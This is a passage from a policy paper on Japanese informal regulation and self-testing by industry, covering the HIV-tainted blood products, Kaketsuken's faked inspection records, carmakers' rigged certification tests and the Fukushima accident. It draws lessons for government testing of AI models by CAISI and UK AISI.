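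From 2002, a committee of outsiders reviewed the plan, and government advisory councils checked the industries' progress. Keidanren reported that average emissions for 2008 to 2012 were about 12% below the 1990 level, well beyond its goal.

Critics asked whether the targets had made firms do anything they would not have done anyway. Firms save money by using less fuel, so some improvement was likely even without a plan. Several industries met their targets years early and then adopted tougher ones, which could mean they had worked hard or that the original targets were easy. The 2008 financial crisis also reduced production and therefore emissions. Defenders could point out that Japanese industry was already fairly efficient in 1990, so further savings were harder to find.

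Emissions figures cannot settle this, because they do not show what emissions would have been without the plan. The outside committee could check an association's arithmetic much more easily than its judgement of what was technically possible, which depended on information from the companies. A city negotiating with a single factory at least had its own view of the right limit and a reason to push for it. Under Keidanren's plan, the industry proposed the target, and outsiders mostly checked whether the industry had met it.

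An agency faces the same problem if an AI developer chooses the score at which its model counts as dangerous. Even if independent testers measure the score perfectly, the developer may have set the threshold where it expected its model to pass.

### Inspectors in Japan and the United States

Kazumasu Aoki and John Cioffi (1999) used fieldwork to compare how officials in Japan and the United States regulated industrial waste at similar plants belonging to the same multinational company. Aoki, Robert Kagan and Lee Axelrad (2000) made a similar comparison for factory wastewater, also through fieldwork. In both studies the American plants faced more detailed rules and a greater risk of formal penalties, while Japanese officials relied more on discussion and advice. The researchers did not find that the Japanese plants controlled pollution less well as a result, and the American approach cost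 more.

The studies are evidence that strict enforcement doesn't require fines. But they covered very few plants, and a company that lets researchers in is probably not among the worst polluters. The Japanese inspectors also had binding laws behind them. The studies therefore show that officials with legal powers often don't need to use them, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, but not how the same company would have treated an inspector who had no powers.

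Officials may also hesitate to use the powers they have. Hirata's *Regulatory Ambiguity* (2016) studied how Japanese local offices enforced new rules on contaminated soil and groundwater, using a national survey, interviews with officials and firms, and two weeks of observation. This kind of pollution is hard to see, so an official often cannot know whether a site is dangerous until somebody investigates it. The laws were vague about when to require an investigation, which can impose a heavy burden on the business.

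An official in this position can mistakenly burden a harmless business or leave a dangerous site alone. Hirata found that officials generally worried more about the first mistake. The business would object at once, and many officials lacked the legal training to answer it. Hardly anyone would complain about the second mistake, because members of the public paid little attention to enforcement and rarely sued.

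Officials gained confidence by asking other offices what they had done in similar cases. An official who could tell a company that neighbouring cities read the law the same way was in a stronger position to insist. Offices in groups that met regularly consulted one another more and generally enforced the law more strictly. The meetings may not explain the whole difference, because stricter offices may have been keener to join. Some groups were stricter than others even after Hirata allowed for other factors, which suggests that a group can agree on a lenient reading as well as a strict one.

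Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is more like inspecting soil than measuring smoke, because the danger is uncertain. A developer whose launch is delayed will complain immediately, while the public may never learn about a fault that the testers missed. Hirata's findings are a reason for CAISI and UK AISI to compare their judgements regularly, so that neither has to defend an unwelcome result alone.

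### Why American firms follow guidance

Firms in the United States also follow guidance that they could lawfully ignore. The largest study of why they do so is *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo. It draws on a project for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation, including current and former officials, industry lawyers and executives, and staff of non-governmental organisations (Parrillo, on the blog Notice & Comment). Parrillo (2018) told Congress that the study focused on documents that were supposed to bind neither the agency nor the public.

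Many of the interviews supported businesses' complaint that this guidance binds them in practice. Parrillo traced the pressure to four main incentives:

- A firm that needs an agency's approval for a product or a permit usually finds it quicker to follow the guidance than to argue.
- A firm that inspectors visit often, under rules too complicated to obey perfectly, wants a reputation for good faith. Following guidance helps it to earn one.
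- If the agency can bring an enforcement case, the cost of fighting it, or the penalty for losing, may be too high to risk.
- Many firms employ compliance staff, whose training and careers give them a reason to take the agency's views seriously.

Officials did not have to threaten anyone for these incentives to work. Parrillo also found that officials who applied guidance rigidly often had legitimate reasons. Considering each firm's request for an exception takes time, and a firm that had followed the guidance would think it unfair if a competitor were excused from it.

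Interviews are good at uncovering motives, but they cannot show how often firms comply. People who work with guidance may also remember the times it caused trouble better than the times they ignored it. Still, the findings fit the Japanese evidence well. An American company and a Japanese builder have much the same reason to cooperate while waiting for a permit, whatever the differences in national culture.

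The first three incentives depend on powers to approve products, inspect firms or bring cases against them, and CAISI has none of these. The fourth incentive is more promising, because frontier developers employ safety researchers who may want outside testing and can argue for it inside the company. But executives can overrule them when a launch date is close.

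## Guidance on medicines: harm, concealment and useful advice

Japan's health ministry has the powers that CAISI lacks. It approves medicines, oversees inspections of the factories that make them and can order a company to recall a dangerous product. Even so, it has often preferred to ask companies to act rather than order them to. The worst results came in the 1980s, when it let drug makers decide whether to withdraw blood products that carried HIV.

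### Blood products and HIV

People with haemophilia bleed dangerously because their blood lacks a clotting factor, usually factor VIII or factor IX. By the early 1980s many treated themselves with concentrates made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. About 90% of the concentrate in Japan came from American plasma. Heating a concentrate could kill viruses in it, and in March 1983 the American drug regulator approved the first heated factor VIII, made by Travenol.

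*International Responses to the Risk of HIV in the Blood Supply* (1997), part of a Canadian public inquiry, describes how Japanese officials reacted to that risk. When Travenol wanted to sell its heated product in Japan, the ministry first considered approving it as a mere change in manufacturing method, then decided to require clinical trials. In July 1983 it told importers to supply certificates stating that their plasma did not come from donors at high risk of AIDS. The ministry did not ban unheated imports, as the national haemophilia association demanded in August, or bring in heated concentrate as an emergency measure, which a subcommittee of its AIDS research group considered in September.

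Officials had some reason to hesitate. They worried about side effects, and researchers did not show that heat killed this kind of virus until September 1984, or that heated concentrate protected patients until February 1985. But commercial motives may also have played a part. The ministry's 1996 investigation concluded that officials had not decided on scientific and medical grounds alone, but the officials denied this. According to The Pharma Letter's *Japanese HIV findings contradict MHW claims*, Travenol's former president told parliament that the demand for trials was a sudden reversal decided by "powers both in and out of the Ministry". Travenol was a competitor that lost sales because of the decision, so he was not a neutral witness.

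Green Cross, the country's largest importer of plasma products, was among the domestic firms that gained from the delay. Feldman's *Blood Justice* reports that retiring ministry officials almost always found a comfortable post there. One of them, Renzo Matsushita, ran the ministry's pharmaceutical bureau and later became president of Green Cross. This is a very strong form of amakudari, the practice of retiring officials taking jobs in the industries they oversaw. It is a good reason to suspect regulatory capture, but it doesn't prove that capture caused the delay.

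By late 1984 American makers had stopped selling unheated concentrate in the United States and were offering it to their Japanese subsidiaries. Japan's use of the imported product peaked in 1985. Early estimates were that 2,000 of the country's 5,000 haemophiliacs had caught HIV, though Feldman thinks the true number was about 1,500. Most of them probably caught it between 1983 and 1985.

Informal regulation does not fully explain this failure. Feldman found that American and French policy failed in similar ways and at similar times, and close to half of the haemophiliacs in those countries caught the virus as well. West German authorities did not order a recall of unheated products either. The case against guidance is stronger for the period after heated concentrate went on sale in Japan, when officials no longer had to weigh the danger against a shortage.

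### A recall that nobody checked

The ministry approved heated factor VIII from five companies in July 1985, and heated factor IX from Green Cross and Cutter Japan that December. At two meetings that month, members of its advisory committees urged the ministry to act against unheated products once it had approved heated ones. Officials recorded this advice in the minutes, and the ministry then left it to the makers to withdraw the unheated products.

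Between January 13 and February 10, 1986, Green Cross sold 160 bottles of unheated factor IX to a trading company, which sold seven of them to a hospital in Osaka. In April a doctor there gave three bottles to a patient with liver disease, although there were other ways to control the bleeding. The patient caught HIV and died in December 1995.

Accounts differ on what the ministry asked the makers to do. The Pharma Letter, citing ministry documents, reported that officials had asked for a voluntary recall and that there was more than enough heated product to meet demand. A Green Cross spokesman said in 1996 that the ministry had not asked for a recall and that the company had struggled to make enough heated concentrate. The courts found that safe supplies had been sufficient, at least for factor IX.

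The ministry did not check whether companies had done what it asked. In a 1987 survey, Green Cross told officials that it had finished recalling unheated factor VIII by October 1985 and unheated factor IX by May 1986. The ministry did not discover that this was false until it inspected the company in 1996. Green Cross had been distributing unheated concentrate as late as December 1986 and had not recalled it until 1988.

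The ministry was no more open about its own conduct. Officials had told the courts and parliament that files from the period did not exist or were missing. Naoto Kan, who became health minister in January 1996, ordered a search that found them. The files showed that officials had known as early as 1983 that AIDS probably spread through blood. In March the government and five companies settled with the patients for 45 million yen each, of which the government paid 44%. Matsushita and two other former presidents of Green Cross later pleaded guilty to professional negligence, and in February 2000 a court sentenced them to 16 to 24 months in prison.

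### The official who failed to act

Prosecutors also charged Akihito Matsumura, who ran the ministry's Biologics and Antibiotics Division from July 1984 to June 1986. His lawyers argued that guidance only encourages voluntary action, so no official can have a duty to give it. In March 2008 the Supreme Court of Japan accepted this as a general rule but upheld his conviction.

The Court relied on three facts. If doctors went on using the unheated products, patients would almost inevitably catch HIV, and most of those infected would die. Doctors and patients could not tell contaminated bottles from clean ones, so they could not protect themselves. And because the state had approved the products, companies and doctors were likely to carry on as before unless the ministry announced a clear policy. The danger was serious enough to justify a binding order. Matsumura therefore had to act, but persuading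 the companies to withdraw the products would have been enough, provided that he could reasonably expect persuasion to work.

The trial court had acquitted Matsumura over an earlier patient, who received unheated concentrate in May and June 1985, because people knew too little about the virus at the time. According to The Japan Times' *Ex-health official guilty in patient's AIDS death* (2001), his conviction was the first of an individual Japanese bureaucrat for an official decision.

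Informal regulation might appeal to officials because they are hard to blame for requests they never made. The 2008 ruling removes some of that protection, but its reasoning is narrow because it depended on a known and deadly danger, the state's earlier approval of the product and binding powers that the ministry held in reserve. An agency that tests AI models under voluntary agreements has not approved the models and cannot stop their release, so its officials could defend themselves much more easily.

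### Kaketsuken and the announced inspections

The Chemo-Sero-Therapeutic Research Institute (Kaketsuken), which made vaccines and blood products, was one of the five companies in the 1996 settlement. When it settled, it was already deceiving the ministry about a separate matter.

A Japanese drug approval covers the production method as well as the drug, and a maker needs permission to change the method. Pharma Manufacturing's *Japan's Kaketsuken Raided; 40 Years of Illegal Additives, Cover-Ups* (2015) reports that Kaketsuken had used improper methods since 1974 and had falsified records for government inspections since around 1995. Fierce Pharma's *Japan's Kaketsuken at center of major vaccine, blood product records fraud* reports that the company kept two sets of production records, one of them a fake for inspectors. Staff marked certain pages with a code so they could remove them quickly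 before an inspector saw the file. They also forged old reports, aged the paper with ultraviolet light, and answered inspectors' questions from a script. The deception covered 31 production processes.

The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews medicines and inspects factories for the ministry, visited Kaketsuken 21 times in ten years without uncovering the fraud, according to Pharma Japan's *Problems at Kaketsuken Remained Undetected Despite 21 On-Site Inspections over 10-Year Period* (2015). Like the Bank of Japan's quarter-end checks, the inspections were announced, which gave the company time to prepare. The same preparations defeated every visit, so repeating the inspections on the same terms added very little. If each visit had instead had an independent 10% chance of uncovering the fraud, the chance that at least one of the 21 would succeed would have been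 about 89%.

The fraud came to light in 2015 because somebody gave the ministry information. Kaketsuken had first given a government committee a different account of how the fraud was discovered, but withdrew it that July. To know what to look for, the ministry needed the findings of a panel that the company had set up. The panel reported on December 2, and the ministry inspected the premises the next day (The Japan Times, 2015).

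The ministry then had to decide what to do with a company whose products patients needed. Pharma Japan's *Probe Finds Kaketsuken’s GMP Violations “Extremely Malicious”, MHLW to Impose Penalty* reports that in October 2015, before the panel had reported, a government committee let Kaketsuken resume shipments of one blood product because substitutes might run short. In January 2016 the ministry suspended the company's business for 110 days, the longest such penalty until then, but exempted some products. A citizens' group complained that Kaketsuken could keep profiting from the exempt products and called for a surcharge.

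The health minister also suggested that he would not let Kaketsuken stay in business as it was. Kaketsuken negotiated to transfer its vaccine business to the drug maker Astellas, but Pharma Japan reports that in September 2016 a ministry official was still insisting that a transfer was necessary. A new company, KM Biologics, took over in 2018. The ministry could suspend Kaketsuken for a few months, but closing it would have hurt patients, so the ministry used pressure and negotiation to get new owners. A government whose departments relied on one developer's AI models would have similar trouble punishing that developer.

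Even the clean-up depended partly on the company's word. The ministry ordered Kaketsuken to check whether it was making all 56 of its products by the approved methods. Pharma Japan's *Kaketsuken Wraps Up Blanket Re-Inspection, Says There’s No Quality or Safety Concern* (2016) attributes the reassurance in its title to a company spokesperson. The products may well have been safe, but after twenty years of forged records the company's assurance was weak evidence.

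### Generic drugs and surprise visits

Officials soon found similar misconduct among makers of generic drugs. In late 2020 patients taking an antifungal medicine from Kobayashi Kako blacked out because the company had accidentally mixed a sleeping drug into it. More than 200 people reported ill effects. Officials found false production records there too, and in February 2021 they suspended the company for 116 days. A month later they ordered Nichi-Iko, one of the country's largest generic makers, to halt production for 32 days because it had reprocessed tablets that failed quality tests. In 2023 Sawai Pharmaceutical admitted that staff had moved the contents of old capsules into fresh ones before testing how well they dissolved. These suspensions contributed to drug shortages that lasted for years, so the ministry again had to weigh punishing companies against keeping medicines available.

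In 2021 the ministry told prefectures, which inspect most generic factories, to make more visits without notice. A surprise visit leaves staff no time to remove pages or rehearse answers. It is less useful against a company that records false figures every day, since those records are ready whenever the inspector arrives. In that case inspectors have to test the products themselves or get a tip from an employee. In 2025 parliament added another sanction by letting the health minister order a company to replace the executive responsible for complying with drug law.

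PMDA's *GMP/GCTP Annual Report FY 2024* says that an international team reassessed the agency in March 2025 and judged its inspections favourably. Inspectors still found violations at Japanese factories that fiscal year, and some led to business suspensions. It is hard to know whether misconduct remained common or inspectors had become better at catching it.

### Advice that companies want

PMDA also advises drug makers, usually for a fee, and they can lawfully ignore the advice. A company planning a clinical trial can ask whether it has chosen the right patients, dose and measure of success. It can ask for more advice as results arrive.

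The advice is voluntary, but the later notification and approval are mandatory. *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* sets out the procedure. The company must notify the ministry at least 31 days before starting the first human trial of a new active ingredient. PMDA has 30 days to review the plan, and if it finds a problem with patient protection, the ministry can suspend the start. Most companies take advice before notifying the ministry. *Comparison of Current Regulatory Status for Gene-Based Vaccines* calls such a consultation "not mandatory but highly recommended", because it can reveal a problem that would be difficult to solve within the 30 days. After the trials, the company still needs approval to sell the drug.

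The best evidence on whether advice helps comes from Europe, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers a similar service. A 2010 study by Jan Regnström and colleagues examined 188 applications that the EMA decided between 2004 and 2007. Companies that had obtained advice were not significantly more likely to win approval, but those that had followed it were. A 2015 study by Hofer and colleagues at the EMA looked at companies whose trial plans the agency had criticised. More than 80% of those that changed their plans later succeeded, compared with about 40% of those that did not.

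A gap that large probably reflects some real benefit, but good companies may also be better at following advice. Regnström and colleagues found that larger companies won approval more often, and a large company can more easily afford the bigger trial that an adviser recommends. A small company may ignore the advice because it is short of money, and then fail to win approval for the same reason.

The type of drug can bias the comparison the other way. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* covers 96 European applications, 18 of which involved no advice meeting. Companies skipped advice for 22% of small-molecule drugs and 13% of biotechnology products. Most of the drugs without advice belonged to a class that already had approved members, so their makers had earlier trials to copy. If companies seek advice mainly on harder cases, a simple comparison of approval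 rates or review times will make advice look less useful than it is. This may be partly why merely obtaining advice made no clear difference in the earlier study.

Another problem with using approval to measure success is that the agency that gives the advice also judges the application, and its reviewers may be more lenient with a company that followed the advice. A fairer test would give advice to a random selection of the companies that wanted it, then have reviewers judge the trials without knowing which companies had received it. Agencies are unlikely to agree to that, but a more practical study could compare companies that applied just before and just after an agency expanded its advice service, adjusting for drug type and company size.

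Researchers have less evidence on Japan. *Clinical data required for the approval of pediatric pharmaceuticals in Japan* describes early consultation as crucial for getting children's medicines approved, but offers this as a recommendation, without measuring the effect. It also notes that PMDA does not publish the minutes of its detailed discussions with applicants during a review, so outsiders can't easily learn which objections a company accepted or whether PMDA dropped any.

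Still, companies have a financial reason to take this advice seriously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug would earn its maker 30 billion yen after approval, and that PMDA suggests a larger trial that would cost an extra 1 billion yen. If the larger trial raises the chance of approval from 60% to 70%, it is worth 3 billion yen to the company, which should run it even if nobody would punish it for declining. That 3 billion yen corresponds to the developer's own gain from a real test in the theory section's testing condition, and it exceeds the extra cost. If PMDA could not refuse approval, most of that gain would disappear and the larger trial might just look expensive.

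This also helps explain how the same agency could give useful advice to companies while Kaketsuken was deceiving its inspectors. A company that wants approval has to convince PMDA with evidence, so it has a reason to find the weaknesses in its trial early. Kaketsuken already had its approvals, so admitting that it had departed from them could only cost it money, and the inspectors relied on records Kaketsuken had written itself.

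Approval power does not guarantee a good test, however. It makes the company want a trial that the agency will accept, so if the agency asks the wrong question, the company will carefully answer it. A company may also be tempted to falsify a trial when so much money depends on the result. CAISI can give AI developers similar expert advice, but it has no approval power. Its advice is therefore worth following only if the developer wants to fix the fault for its own reasons, or if someone else, such as a large customer or an insurer, insists on a credible test.

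## Guidance where makers test their own products: cars and nuclear plants

Japanese carmakers, like drug makers, need the government's approval before they can mass-produce a model, but they run many of the approval tests themselves, and some falsified them. Nuclear utilities also needed a licence to build and run a reactor, but from 1992 the government left preparation for the worst accidents to them, and they omitted the hardest questions.

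### What the ministry sees and what it takes on trust

In principle, the Japanese state inspects every car before it goes on the road. For mass-produced cars it approves the design instead, a procedure called type approval. As the transport ministry's study group on type-approval misconduct (2024) explains, a government laboratory checks whether the model meets safety and environmental standards. The maker then inspects each finished car itself. The ministry audits the makers and can revoke an approval obtained dishonestly.

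Toyota (2024) described three ways to produce the evidence for an approval. An examiner can watch the test, the maker can run the test in-house and submit the results, or the maker can submit data from tests it ran while developing the car, if those tests match what the rules require. In the last two cases, the laboratory judges the maker's report instead of watching the test.

Regulators would find it hard to watch every test, and trusting the maker saves both sides a great deal of work. Toyota alone certifies about 50 models a year and submitted around 7,000 reports over ten years, and a single report on pedestrian safety can cover many separate impacts.

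### Mitsubishi Motors and the power to order a recall

Vehicle recalls in Japan began as guidance. In June 1969, before any rule on recalls existed, the ministry issued a circular and started accepting notices from makers, according to its chronology. A ministerial rule followed within months. The minister had no power to recommend a recall until 1995. Even then, if a maker refused, the ministry could only publicise the refusal, as a ministry chart of the 2002 reform shows.

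The system depended on makers reporting their own defects, but Mitsubishi Motors hid customers' complaints for decades. The ministry found out in 2000, after inspectors received a tip about where to look. Just Auto's *Japan Mitsubishi discloses more defect covering up* reports that the company recalled about 2 million vehicles worldwide. The Japan Times' *MMC slapped on wrist for concealing auto defects* (2000) reports that the company was fined 4 million yen, or about $37,400, for its secret repairs.

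Parliament responded with a law that took effect in January 2003. The minister could now order a recall. The maximum fine for a company that lied to the ministry rose from 200,000 yen to 200 million, and individuals could go to prison for up to a year.

By then another defect had killed Shiho Okamoto. *Safety Scandal Shames Mitsubishi* (Faiola, 2004) describes how a 220-pound wheel came off a Mitsubishi truck in Yokohama in January 2002 and struck her as she walked home with her two young sons. The company blamed poor maintenance and admitted only in 2004 that the wheel hubs were defective. The clean-up after 2000 had evidently missed a lot. In 2004 the company also found about 160,000 cars, across 17 models, that might need a recall because staff had repaired safety defects secretly.

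Prosecutors charged the company and three former executives with making a false report about the hubs. A lower court acquitted them in 2006 because, in its view, the minister had never formally demanded a report. The Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittals in 2008, and the company promised to prevent a recurrence, according to Automotive Fleet. The case shows that when an official requests information informally, it may be unclear later whether a false answer was a crime.

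The new power to order recalls could not have exposed the hub defect, because officials must know about a defect before they can order a recall. The ministry's measures of June 2004 therefore focused on getting information from people other than the maker. Officials arranged to exchange accident reports regularly with the police, and to get breakdown records from the motorists' federation and lists of car parts found on motorways. They had been auditing dealers just before each audit of the maker, which revealed when the maker's audit was coming, so they planned to visit dealers throughout the year instead. From 2006 the government laboratory could also test suspect vehicles itself.

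Recalls rose from 204 in the year to March 2004 to a record 438 the next year. A government white paper on road safety attributes the rise partly to the scandal, so we cannot credit it all to the new powers. Most recalls are still voluntary in form. According to the ministry's outline of the current system, the maker decides on a recall and notifies the ministry, and officials use guidance or an audit if the maker's response looks inadequate. They issue a recommendation or an order if the maker still does not act and accidents are frequent. This system resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but Japan added the upper levels only after guidance had failed.

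### How Daihatsu passed its crash tests

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-impact tests on four models for foreign markets. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The cars on sale had no such notches. Someone had reported the problem to an outside body, even though the company had an internal hotline, which had received 1,968 reports since 2011.

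The independent committee that investigated Daihatsu (2023) interviewed 147 people and surveyed almost 3,700. It found 174 further irregularities, the oldest from 1989:

- 143 false statements in test reports;
- 28 cases of tampering with a vehicle or test equipment;
- 3 cases of manipulating the underlying data.

Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024) reports that Daihatsu's misconduct affected 64 models, counting export and discontinued ones. These included every model that Daihatsu was then making or developing for Japan.

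Most of the false statements were mundane. One tester did a headrest test only on the passenger side and reported the result as the driver's. Another ran a pedestrian test slightly too fast and wrote down a permitted speed to avoid explaining the error.

The airbag cases were more serious. In a side collision, a sensor has to detect the impact and a control unit has to fire the airbag at the right moment. The control unit was not ready for some of the tests, so staff fired the airbags with a timer. Such a test can show that an airbag protects a dummy once it inflates, but not whether the airbag would inflate in a real crash.

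An examiner's presence did not always prevent staff from falsifying results. Before a frontal crash test in 1998, staff prepared data on the dummy's head from an earlier rehearsal. They ran the test in front of the examiner, then switched the data in the measuring system and handed over the rehearsal figures.

The committee blamed deadlines. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its schedules left no time for anything to go wrong. Design decisions often ran late but the sales date did not change, which left less time for the approval tests at the end. Each crash test destroyed a car, and cost-cutting limited how many cars the testers had. Colleagues in other departments assumed that a car would pass. The committee described the people who cheated as ordinary employees whom the company had cornered, and found almost no sign that managers had told them to cheat.

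Irregularities were more common from 2014 on, when Daihatsu was pushing hard for faster development. That fits the committee's explanation, though recent misconduct is also easier to find because more records survive. In 2019 and 2020, mistakes in several applications led staff to tell senior managers that the schedule was too short, and management added two weeks.

In terms of the testing condition from the theory section, an honest test was burdensome because a failure could delay the launch, and cheating was unlikely to be detected. From 2013, the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the report for the government. Pre-deployment testing of an AI model also comes at the end of development, shortly before the planned launch.

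The committee left it to Daihatsu to check whether the cars were safe. According to the ministry's announcement, Daihatsu told it in December 2023 that it had confirmed 141 of 142 domestic irregularities as harmless. The ministry then inspected the company and raised the count of irregularities to 156. In January 2024 it ordered Daihatsu to correct its procedures and revoked the approval of three small commercial vehicles whose airbags staff had set off with a timer during testing. The government laboratory later found that these vehicles did not meet the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear collision.

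### Toyota, Honda and the others

The ministry told 85 companies to check their own applications. By the end of May 2024, five more makers had reported misconduct, and inspectors visited each of them. The table gives the ministry's final figures.

| Maker | Models | One example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 14 | Using a timer to fire airbags | Correction order |
| Honda | 22 | False entries in noise test reports | Guidance |
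| Mazda | 5 | Rewriting engine software for a power test | Guidance |
| Yamaha | 3 | Noise tests under the wrong conditions | Guidance |
| Suzuki | 1 | False entries in a brake test report | Inspection only, as it had already taken preventive measures |

Suzuki falsified stopping distances for one model, the Alto. This affected about 26,000 cars, according to Asia News Network's *Japan Transport Ministry to finish tests on six vehicle models*.

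Toyota's case is the best evidence on how far to rely on a company's review of itself. Toyota went through tens of thousands of test results, reported misconduct on seven models, and in July told the ministry that it had found nothing more. The ministry's inspectors then found misconduct on seven others, four of them still in production. In one steering test, staff had used the wrong type of steering wheel and replaced the photograph in the report with one of the right type. The inspectors also found that Toyota had not fully described the misconduct on two of the models it had reported.

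Toyota may have missed these cases by honest mistake, given the amount of paperwork. But inspectors doubled the number of models known to be affected within about two months, so a company's report that it has looked and found no more is weak evidence by itself. Bloomberg's *Toyota Hit With First Corrective Order for Skirting Safety Tests* (2024) reports that a ministry official called the irregularities "extensive and intentional".

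### The defence that the tests were harder

Toyota argued that several of its tests were stricter than the rule. The rule tests for fuel leaks in a rear collision by hitting the car with a 1,100 kg trolley. Toyota used an 1,800 kg trolley, which carries 64% more energy at the same speed. In a pedestrian test, it fired the dummy head at 65 degrees instead of 50, which it considered more severe.

Honda (2024) gave a similar explanation for its noise tests. A maker may have to repeat a test if a later design change makes the car heavier. Honda tested cars above the permitted weight, expecting the results to cover later changes, and then reported a false weight within the permitted range.

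The defence has some merit. A car that survives a heavier blow will probably survive a lighter one, and the ministry later confirmed that all seven models Toyota had reported met the standards. Nobody has shown that Toyota's rear-collision tests put a driver in danger. If a rule makes companies repeat tests that give them no new information, the ministry should consider changing it, and its study group recommended simpler procedures.

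But a test can be harder in one respect and easier in another. According to the ministry's list of Toyota's violations, the heavy trolley was close in weight to one in an American standard that the United States had abolished by 2006, but differed from it in shape. A trolley's shape determines which part of the car takes the blow. Inspectors also found that Toyota had put dummies in the cars, contrary to the rule, and had altered one car's recorded weight. Someone other than the maker needs to judge whether such a test is stricter, which is possible only if the maker reports what it did.

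The argument does not cover the worst cases. When a Lexus engine failed to reach its target power, staff adjusted its controls and ran the test again. Toyota itself said this case was different in nature. Toyota also said it had used a timer to make sure the airbags inflated in a Crown prototype. According to the ministry's list, the prototype's wiring might have been faulty, which is the kind of problem an approval test should expose.

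Breaking the common rules can also harm a whole industry. Under a 1958 international agreement, member countries accept each other's approvals because everyone runs the same tests. Foreign authorities had approved six of the seven additional Toyota models, so the ministry had to notify those authorities.

### Penalties and new rules

These scandals followed several earlier ones, each of which had led to stricter rules. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors was found to have manipulated fuel-economy figures, and parliament then let the ministry revoke approvals that makers had obtained dishonestly. In 2017 Nissan admitted that unqualified staff had inspected finished cars. Companies had moved such staff off the line on the days of government audits, so the ministry switched to surprise visits. In 2022 the truck maker Hino was found to have falsified tests on all 14 of its current engines.

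Much of the misconduct at Daihatsu and Toyota predated the reforms and came to light because someone finally checked, so it doesn't show that the reforms achieved nothing. The harsher penalties may have deterred some cheating that we will never hear about.

The study group thought the ministry had relied too much on catching and punishing offenders, and that senior managers had never taken approval tests seriously. Under rules the ministry issued in March 2025, a company must describe its internal controls when it applies for approval. The group also proposed taking cars off the production line for testing and examining past offenders more strictly. The production-line tests are the most useful of these measures, because a company cannot substitute a carefully prepared prototype for the car customers buy.

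The group put off two tougher penalties for further study: a charge based on a company's sales, similar to those in Europe and the United States, and a temporary ban on applying for new approvals. The group argued that the companies had already lost sales and public trust, and that a ban would hurt suppliers and dealers who had done nothing wrong.

### A request to prepare for the worst

Nuclear regulators relied even more heavily on the industry they supervised. In May 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, recommended that utilities prepare for severe accidents, in which the reactor core is badly damaged. In July MITI, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, asked the utilities to do this. Officials considered such accidents too unlikely to require a binding rule. Judges and local residents might also have taken a rule as a sign that the existing plants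 were unsafe.

The utilities submitted plans in 1994 and had carried them out by 2002. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) added stronger vents to release pressure, ways of pumping in water from the fire-fighting system, and cables that let one reactor draw electricity from its neighbour. Workers tried to use some of this equipment in 2011, so the request produced real preparations.

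But the plans dealt with accidents that began inside the plant, with a broken pump or an operator's mistake. They left out earthquakes and tsunamis, which can damage several reactors at once, so a reactor that lost power might not be able to borrow electricity from the one next door.

Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* contrasts two approaches to regulation. In the "homework style", the regulator sets a task and treats a pass as proof of safety. In the alternative, which it associates with American nuclear rules, the regulator sets an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and the operator works out how to meet it. The 1992 request had the weaknesses of both, because the utilities largely chose how to prepare and officials then treated the finished plans as a pass.

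### The recheck that was still unfinished in 2011

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued stricter earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had taken over MITI's regulatory role in 2001, asked utilities to recheck their existing plants. NISA had no clear legal power to make an old reactor meet a new standard, or to close one that did not.

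TEPCO submitted an interim report in March 2008 on earthquake risk at one of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors. It had planned to finish by June 2009 but later moved its internal target to January 2016, and NISA allowed the delay.

Meanwhile, in 2008, TEPCO's engineers used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. Executives doubted the assessment and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, a task that would take years. TEPCO told NISA about the estimate on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off almost all its electricity, and three reactor cores melted.

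TEPCO's doubts may have been sincere. Courts acquitted its former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the last acquittals in 2025, accepting that the executives could not have been expected to foresee a wave of that size. But an uncertain warning is a good reason to take cheap precautions, such as making rooms with electrical equipment watertight, while the research continues.

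After Ibaraki prefecture published its own tsunami estimate in 2007, another utility, the Japan Atomic Power Company, built a higher wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai No. 2 plant, though no law required it. The work was not quite complete when the tsunami struck in March 2011, and one of the three emergency generators was disabled, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled down safely. Voluntary action could therefore work, at least where the work needed was modest and someone outside the industry had published an estimate of the hazard.

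### What the Diet's commission concluded

In December 2011 Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, or NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission of inquiry in the Diet's history. Its ten members included a seismologist, lawyers, doctors and a local resident. The commission could demand documents, and it held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

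NAIIC concluded that the accident was man-made and that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. The World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan source, reproduces a passage describing a state in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases". NAIIC found that regulators and utilities had put their organisations' interests ahead of public safety and decided that the reactors would not stop.

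Its most telling evidence was that the Nuclear Safety Commission had told utilities they did not need to consider a long loss of all electricity because it was so improbable, and had then asked the utilities to write the justification. NAIIC obtained the documents only by using its legal powers, after several ordinary requests had failed. NISA also knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. It knew TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave no specific instruction.

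This is much stronger evidence of capture than a retired official on a company's board, because the regulated firms supplied the regulator's reasons. Incompetence explains part of it too, since NISA had less expertise than the utilities and often had to ask them how things worked. The chairman's English preface also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". Several foreign scholars thought this excused the people in charge too easily, and they had a point, because the Tokai No. 2 plant belonged to the same culture.

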